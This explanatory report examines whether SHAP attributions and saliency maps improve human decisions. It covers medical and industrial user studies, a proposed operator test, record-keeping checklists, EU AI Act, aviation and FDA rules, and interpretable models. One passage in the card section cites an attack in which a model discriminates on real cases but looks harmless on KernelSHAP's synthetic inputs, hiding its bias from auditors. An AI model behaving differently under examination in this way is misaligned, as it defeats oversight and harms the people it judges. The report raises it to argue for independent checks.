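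In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to immunotherapy. Each judged ten cases unaided and then with the model's prediction and SHAP values. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65, and sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.87. This is good evidence for the tool as a whole, but the physicians might have done equally well with the prediction alone.

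*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation related to SHAP that also gives values to pairs of features. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately and became more confident. Senior clinicians also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

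This result also calls for caution because He and colleagues adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. They added penalties to the regression that computes the SHAP values, and revised the penalties until a panel of three experts was satisfied. This removes explanations that would puzzle a doctor, but if the model does respond to something medically absurd, the penalties may hide that from the doctor, who needs to know about it.

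Charts of feature weights don't always make people rely on a model more. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes two studies of British general practitioners who used a cancer risk score. In the first, by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the doctors reversed their referral decision only 3% of the time after seeing the score. In the follow-up, by Pálfi and colleagues, a chart of feature weights did not increase the doctors' trust or their use of the advice. More acceptance would be an improvement where people already ignore good advice.

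### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which an explanation raised trust regardless of its quality, and others in which people found longer explanations more plausible. The same may have happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then its explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without changing their accuracy.

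People also turn a list of numbers into a causal story. Bove and colleagues report that users expect machines to give the kind of reasons a person would, and draw on outside knowledge when an explanation seems incomplete. An officer who reads "temperature alarm: 0.15" may think of a failing bearing, although the model has no input for bearings. The story feels like the model's reasoning even though the officer supplied most of it, which makes it easy to misread SHAP values in the usual ways.

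*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with heart specialists and other staff, many of whom liked SHAP partly because it agreed with their experience. One said the top feature was a blood marker of heart strain, as they would have guessed. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. If doctors always expect a feature to matter, seeing it at the top is little evidence that the prediction is right for a particular patient.

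Limited time may make both problems worse. For six of the eight kinds of chart in the fraud study, the median review took at most 6% longer than it did without a chart. Participants must have either examined those charts quickly or spent less time on the rest of the case. But none of these experiments varied the time available, so the evidence that limited time has this effect is weaker.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice may reduce overreliance on it. HospiMedica reports that in the study of skin lesions, people relied more on the AI when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) mentions earlier work in which people often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think.

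### Where explanations helped

In other studies, explanations did help people reject wrong advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied people without medical training who were reading radiology reports. In some tasks, the readers' first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong, and the explanation of that prediction moved readers to the right answer, which extra trust in the AI could not have done.

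*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved radiologists' accuracy more than a list of possible diagnoses did, apparently because they could check the steps and judge whether the advice was right. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the particular image than with ones based on typical examples. This comparison doesn't show that either kind of explanation was better than advice alone.

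Explanations often help less experienced people most. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work in which explanations helped non-experts but not experts, and other work in which explanations of wrong predictions led doctors to choose worse antidepressants. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

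The clearest successes came from tasks where readers had room to improve and could check the explanation against the image or text in front of them. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and see that a step in the reasoning is false, but an officer can't check "vibration alarm: 0.18" because nothing on the machine corresponds to 0.18. The officer can check whether the alarm is on, but the screen already showed that. Readers also have to know what a wrong explanation looks like, as the highlighted bones showed.

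### A test before deployment

With results this mixed, a plant or hospital should test its own explanation on its own staff. A small test could run as follows:

1. Choose 40 past cases in which the right action is now known. Include 12 in which the model was wrong, some of them needless shutdowns and some missed failures. Use the model's real mistakes and the explanations the software really gives for them, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot.
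2. Recruit 20 people who will use the system, and give them no more time than they would have at work.
3. Show each person half of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones with advice alone, and the rest with the explanation too. Swap the halves for half of the people, so that every case appears both ways.
4. Record each decision and how long it took, and don't tell people whether they were right until the end.
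5. For each version, work out the share of right recommendations that people followed and the share of wrong ones that they rejected.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a similar procedure with SHAP. In each of 15 tasks, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Recording the first choice shows who changed their mind, but it may also make people more careful. The test should include this step only if users of the real system will also have to record a first choice.

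This design gives 120 decisions on wrong advice for each version. If those decisions are independent, the rates at which people reject the wrong advice must differ by roughly 12 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Showing that an explanation lowers the rejection rate by no more than 5 points would take about 740 such decisions per version. A small test can therefore detect a large benefit but can't show that an explanation is harmless, so advice alone should be the default unless the explanation clearly helps.

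Whether a difference is worth having depends on how often the model is wrong in real use and what the mistakes cost. The explanation is worth showing if

(1 − e) × a × B + e × r × C > 0

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong in real use, a is the change in the share of right advice followed, r is the change in the share of wrong advice rejected, B is the benefit of following a right recommendation and C is the cost of following a wrong one.

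Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong in real use. The explanation raises rejection of wrong advice from 50% to 70% but lowers acceptance of right advice from 90% to 87%. In 1,000 recommendations, it prevents 10 wrong actions and loses about 28 right ones. Showing it makes sense only if a wrong action does nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good. The plant should do this calculation separately for recommendations to shut down and to keep running, because a needless shutdown may lose a day's output, while a missed failure may kill someone.

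Raw accuracy in the test would be misleading, because 30% of the test recommendations are wrong, compared with 5% at work. Frequent mistakes may also make people more suspicious during the test, so rejection rates at work may be lower for both versions. A rise in confidence or trust alone doesn't justify showing the explanation. If people also reject wrong advice less often, that rise is a reason to leave the explanation out.

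A study with enough participants would benefit from a version in which explanations are shuffled between cases. If shuffled explanations change decisions as much as real ones, people are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

When an explanation doesn't help, the system could withhold recommendations that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 125 clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions with 134 from whom the researchers withheld them. Withholding them recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment. A real system would also have to estimate which of its predictions were inaccurate, so this option needs the same kind of test.

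## What to write in the record, and what the rules require

A plant that decides not to show operators an explanation may still keep one on file. Suppose that two years after the shutdown, an investigator finds only "vibration alarm 0.18, temperature alarm 0.15" in the compressor's file. A comparison with a healthy machine would have given 0.20 and 0.30. The investigator can't tell from the file which comparison the plant made, or that the vibration alarm made no difference to the recommendation.

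### A checklist for whoever computes the explanation

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items to report with any attribution. They wrote the list for research papers and call it a proposal, not an agreed standard, but it suits a plant's files too:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data, the case, and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a class score |
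| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the software scaled, smoothed or coloured the result |
| R3 | The background data or reference input |
| R4 | The value function |
| R5 | The path and number of steps, or how the software chose coalitions |
| R6 | Which properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks |
| R7 | The number of samples, the seeds and the likely error |
| R8 | The result of a randomisation test |
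| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that could affect this case |

The first of two short examples shows how a completed checklist can still mislead. It covers TreeSHAP values for a credit model with 14 features, computed with 1,000 reference cases from the training data. Under R7 it reports no sampling error, because TreeSHAP is exact. But TreeSHAP is exact only for the reference cases it is given. If the training set has more than 1,000 rows, a different sample of 1,000 would give somewhat different values. The example also gives a faithfulness score under R9 but no measure of stability.

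A plant also needs to record the threshold and a plain statement of what a reader may conclude, both of which the checklist leaves out. Without the threshold, nobody can connect the score to the shutdown.

### A card for whoever reads it

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, an idea taken from the model cards and datasheets that document models and datasets. The provider has to test the likely interpretations of a SHAP value on the model and write on the card which ones hold. Normally, users have to know this themselves.

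Their card for the German loan applicant, who needs 100 marks in savings, also describes similar applicants. Those younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and advice. The card for the doctor is more technical. It gives the region of similar patients it covers and adds the envelope of real prediction changes to each feature's plot of SHAP values. A card can be useful even when its envelope is so wide that the explanation supports none of the conclusions the reader hoped to draw.

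Günther and colleagues say that software could produce the cards from text templates, but that each method and each kind of reader needs its own design. They leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings. Until then, a plant should include the card in its own test with operators.

Making the provider responsible also means trusting it. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The SHAP values then look harmless, and a card built from them could too. The file should therefore include a copy of the model, the background rows and the code, so that an independent engineer can repeat the work.

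### The compressor's record

The third column shows which entries come from the example and which a real plant would have to measure.

| Entry | Record for the shutdown | Origin of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Vibration alarm (V) on, temperature alarm (T) on | Example |
| Model | score = 0.2 + 0.2V + 0.3T | Example; a real file adds the version and training data |
| Output explained | The score itself, 0.7, not its log-odds | Example |
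| Meaning of the score | Unknown: 0.7 may not mean a 70% risk of failure | Measure, by comparing past scores with failures |
| Threshold and action | Shutdown at 0.45 or more | Example |
| Background data | Whole fleet: V on in 10% of machines, T on in 50%, average score 0.37 | Example; a real file adds dates and the rows used |
| Value function | Marginal | Analyst's choice |
| Estimator and seeds | Exact calculation over all four coalitions; no seed needed | Analyst's choice |
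| SHAP values | V 0.18, T 0.15; total 0.33 = 0.7 − 0.37 | Calculated from the example |
| Spread over reruns | None | Calculated; measure over at least five seeds if the software samples |
| Agreement after retraining | Unknown | Measure |
| Faithfulness check | Averaging V over the fleet lowers the score by 0.18; averaging T lowers it by 0.15 | Calculated from the example |
| Flip conditions | T off: score 0.4, keeps running. V off: score 0.5, still shuts down | Calculated from the example |
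| Condition of the sensors and bearing | Unknown | Measure, by inspection |

The spread is zero only with the whole fleet. With random samples of 100 machines, the SHAP values would have standard deviations of 0.006 for V and 0.015 for T. Entries marked "unknown" should stay in the file, because an investigator who finds no entry for the sensors may assume someone checked them.

From this record, a reader may conclude that:

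- The temperature alarm decided the recommendation, and the vibration alarm made no difference to it.
- The same rule holds for any other machine scored by this version of the model with this threshold, since there are only four possible inputs.
- Compared with the fleet, the vibration alarm raised the score more than the temperature alarm did.

A reader may not conclude that:

- The vibration alarm adds 0.18 to the score. Switching it on adds 0.2, and 0.18 is the difference from the fleet's average. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have made this mistake, treating an attribution as the change in output for one more unit of a feature.
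- The plant can stop maintaining the vibration sensor. With a threshold of 0.60, the shutdown would have needed both alarms.
- The next version of the model will give the same reasons.
- Heat was damaging the compressor, or cooling it would have prevented a failure.

A card for the officer could be much shorter: "The model recommended shutdown because the temperature alarm was on. It would have done so even without the vibration alarm. This explanation does not show what made the machine hot or whether the alarm was correct."

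### What an image decision adds

For an image, the file should include the original picture, the raw attributions and the coloured map, since nobody can reliably recover the values from the colours. The display entry has to state whether the map keeps the signs of the attributions, where the software caps the values, and whether it rescales each map separately. The file should also include the layer used for Grad-CAM, and the box and pre-threshold scores for an object detector.

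Sarpong and Commey's second example, Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, is a good template for these entries. The reference is a copy of the image blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and the path has 200 steps. The integration error is below 1%, based on a comparison with 2,000 steps. The example also reports a randomisation test, a stability score and an insertion score.

Some researchers call an all-zero reference almost always wrong for images, but the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients describes a black image as suitable. With a blurred copy as the reference, the map misses broad patches of colour that the blur leaves unchanged. For a decision that could injure someone, it is safer to file maps for two references and the result of editing the highlighted region.

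### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as judging whether someone should get credit. Others are built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

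The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the consolidated text on what providers must tell deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must, "where applicable", include the information they need to do this and describe any capability the system has to help explain its output. Because of that qualifier, the article does not clearly require every system to produce explanations of individual outputs.

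Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires providers to disclose that SHAP rankings can change when someone retrains the model. They cite the point about circumstances that affect accuracy, but the risks they describe fall under the next point, which covers health and safety. Under that point, their argument is plausible if people act on the ranking, for example by maintaining only the top-ranked sensor, but weaker if an engineer only records it.

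The human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page require that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and halt the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. A SHAP chart could be one of the "interpretation tools and methods" the article mentions. But in the fraud experiment, some charts raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy, so adding a chart may make automation bias worse. A test with real operators would give evidence on whether the chart helps them interpret the output and whether it increases automation bias.

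According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person seriously affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of SHAP values would probably not be enough, because it leaves out the threshold and what the staff did with the score. Günther and colleagues suggest that a deployer could build this explanation from the provider's card.

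It is unclear when people can start using this right. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

The compressor is machinery, which the European Union moved out of the group of products to which the Act's main duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, including ones that reflect Articles 13 and 14. These will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component, which includes a part meant to prevent harm to people or property. Software meant only to improve performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people or property. If the model were a stand-alone safety system for a gas network, it would fall under critical infrastructure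 in Annex III, a category that Article 86 excludes.

None of the three articles names SHAP, saliency maps or any other explanation method. Günther and colleagues expect providers to rely heavily on the technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing, because systems that follow those standards will be presumed to comply.

### Aviation and medical devices

In aviation, the Commission must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes rules for AI safety components. In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) called for explainability, meaning understandable, reliable, relevant and timely information about how a system produces its results. It treated the needs of engineers and investigators separately from those of pilots and other users during operation. In November 2025, EASA proposed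 more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

That definition doesn't depend on a particular method, but an attribution can fail to meet it. A SHAP ranking that changes on every rerun is not reliable, and a pilot with seconds to act may have no use for a chart of 22 features.

The US FDA, with the Canadian and British regulators, published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices in June 2024. The regulators ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA warns that explanation tools and visualisations can mislead users, and recommends that makers test them with the intended users.

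The FDA also authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose results screen lists features by SHAP value, so the agency doesn't object to SHAP in principle. But the authorisation doesn't mean that the FDA accepted SHAP values as evidence that the device is safe, and the agency told clinicians not to rely on the score alone. None of these EU, EASA or FDA provisions requires SHAP or saliency maps, or treats either as sufficient evidence of safety.

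### Attributions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. For the compressor, the main claim might be that the plant can safely act on the model's recommendations. Narrower claims would support it: the model rarely misses a failure, it still works when a sensor breaks, and operators notice when it is wrong.

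An attribution is poor evidence about missed failures, broken sensors or operators. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, the plant would need about 3,000 independent failures, with none missed. A convincing explanation of one shutdown doesn't reduce that number. The plant can get evidence about broken sensors by feeding the model false readings, and about operators by testing them.

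Attributions are better at disproving a claim about a model than at proving one. If the safety case states that the model ignores a sensor known to drift, a single nonzero exact marginal SHAP value for that sensor disproves the statement. Values of zero for every machine would not prove it, because effects can cancel. A saliency map that highlights a hospital's mark gives an engineer a reason to edit out the mark and run the network again. The safety case should record the result of that test and give the map as the reason for running it.

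The requirements are much stricter if the safety case relies on operators using the explanation to catch errors. The explanation is then part of the protection, so the plant has to show that it is faithful and stable, and that operators reject more wrong advice with it than without it.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid much of this work by choosing a simpler model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation can't match a black box on every input, because if it did, it could replace the black box. A reader therefore can't know whether the explanation is right in a particular case. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features. Saliency maps, she wrote, show which part of an image a network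 uses but not how it uses that part.

Her first argument works best against methods such as LIME, which build a simple copy of the model. Exact SHAP values correctly measure an average change in the score, so they aren't inaccurate in the way such a copy can be. But very different models can have the same SHAP values. This weakness still supports her conclusion, because someone who can read the whole model doesn't have to guess which of those models is in use. For the compressor, the formula and threshold reduce to "shut down when the temperature alarm is on", which is shorter and more useful than the two SHAP values.

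The usual argument for a black box is that it may be more accurate, and that a missed tumour does more harm than an unexplained diagnosis. This argument is strongest for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short formula is unlikely to work. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with training examples, but a reader still has to judge whether the network's measure of similarity makes medical sense.

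A readable model can also be wrong about the world. The formula from Zapata Gonzalez's simulated factory was accurate on test data but badly wrong about the effect of changing the batch size, though readers could see that batch size was missing from it. If two sensors nearly always agree, the choice between them is just as arbitrary in a readable formula.

Rudin also proposed, more modestly, that organisations introducing a black box should report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A plant or hospital can do this before it buys anything. If a short formula catches as many failures with no more false alarms, there is little reason to use a forest of a thousand trees and explain it afterwards. If the forest does better, the file should record how much better, so that whoever approves the forest knows what the plant gains from a model that nobody can read.
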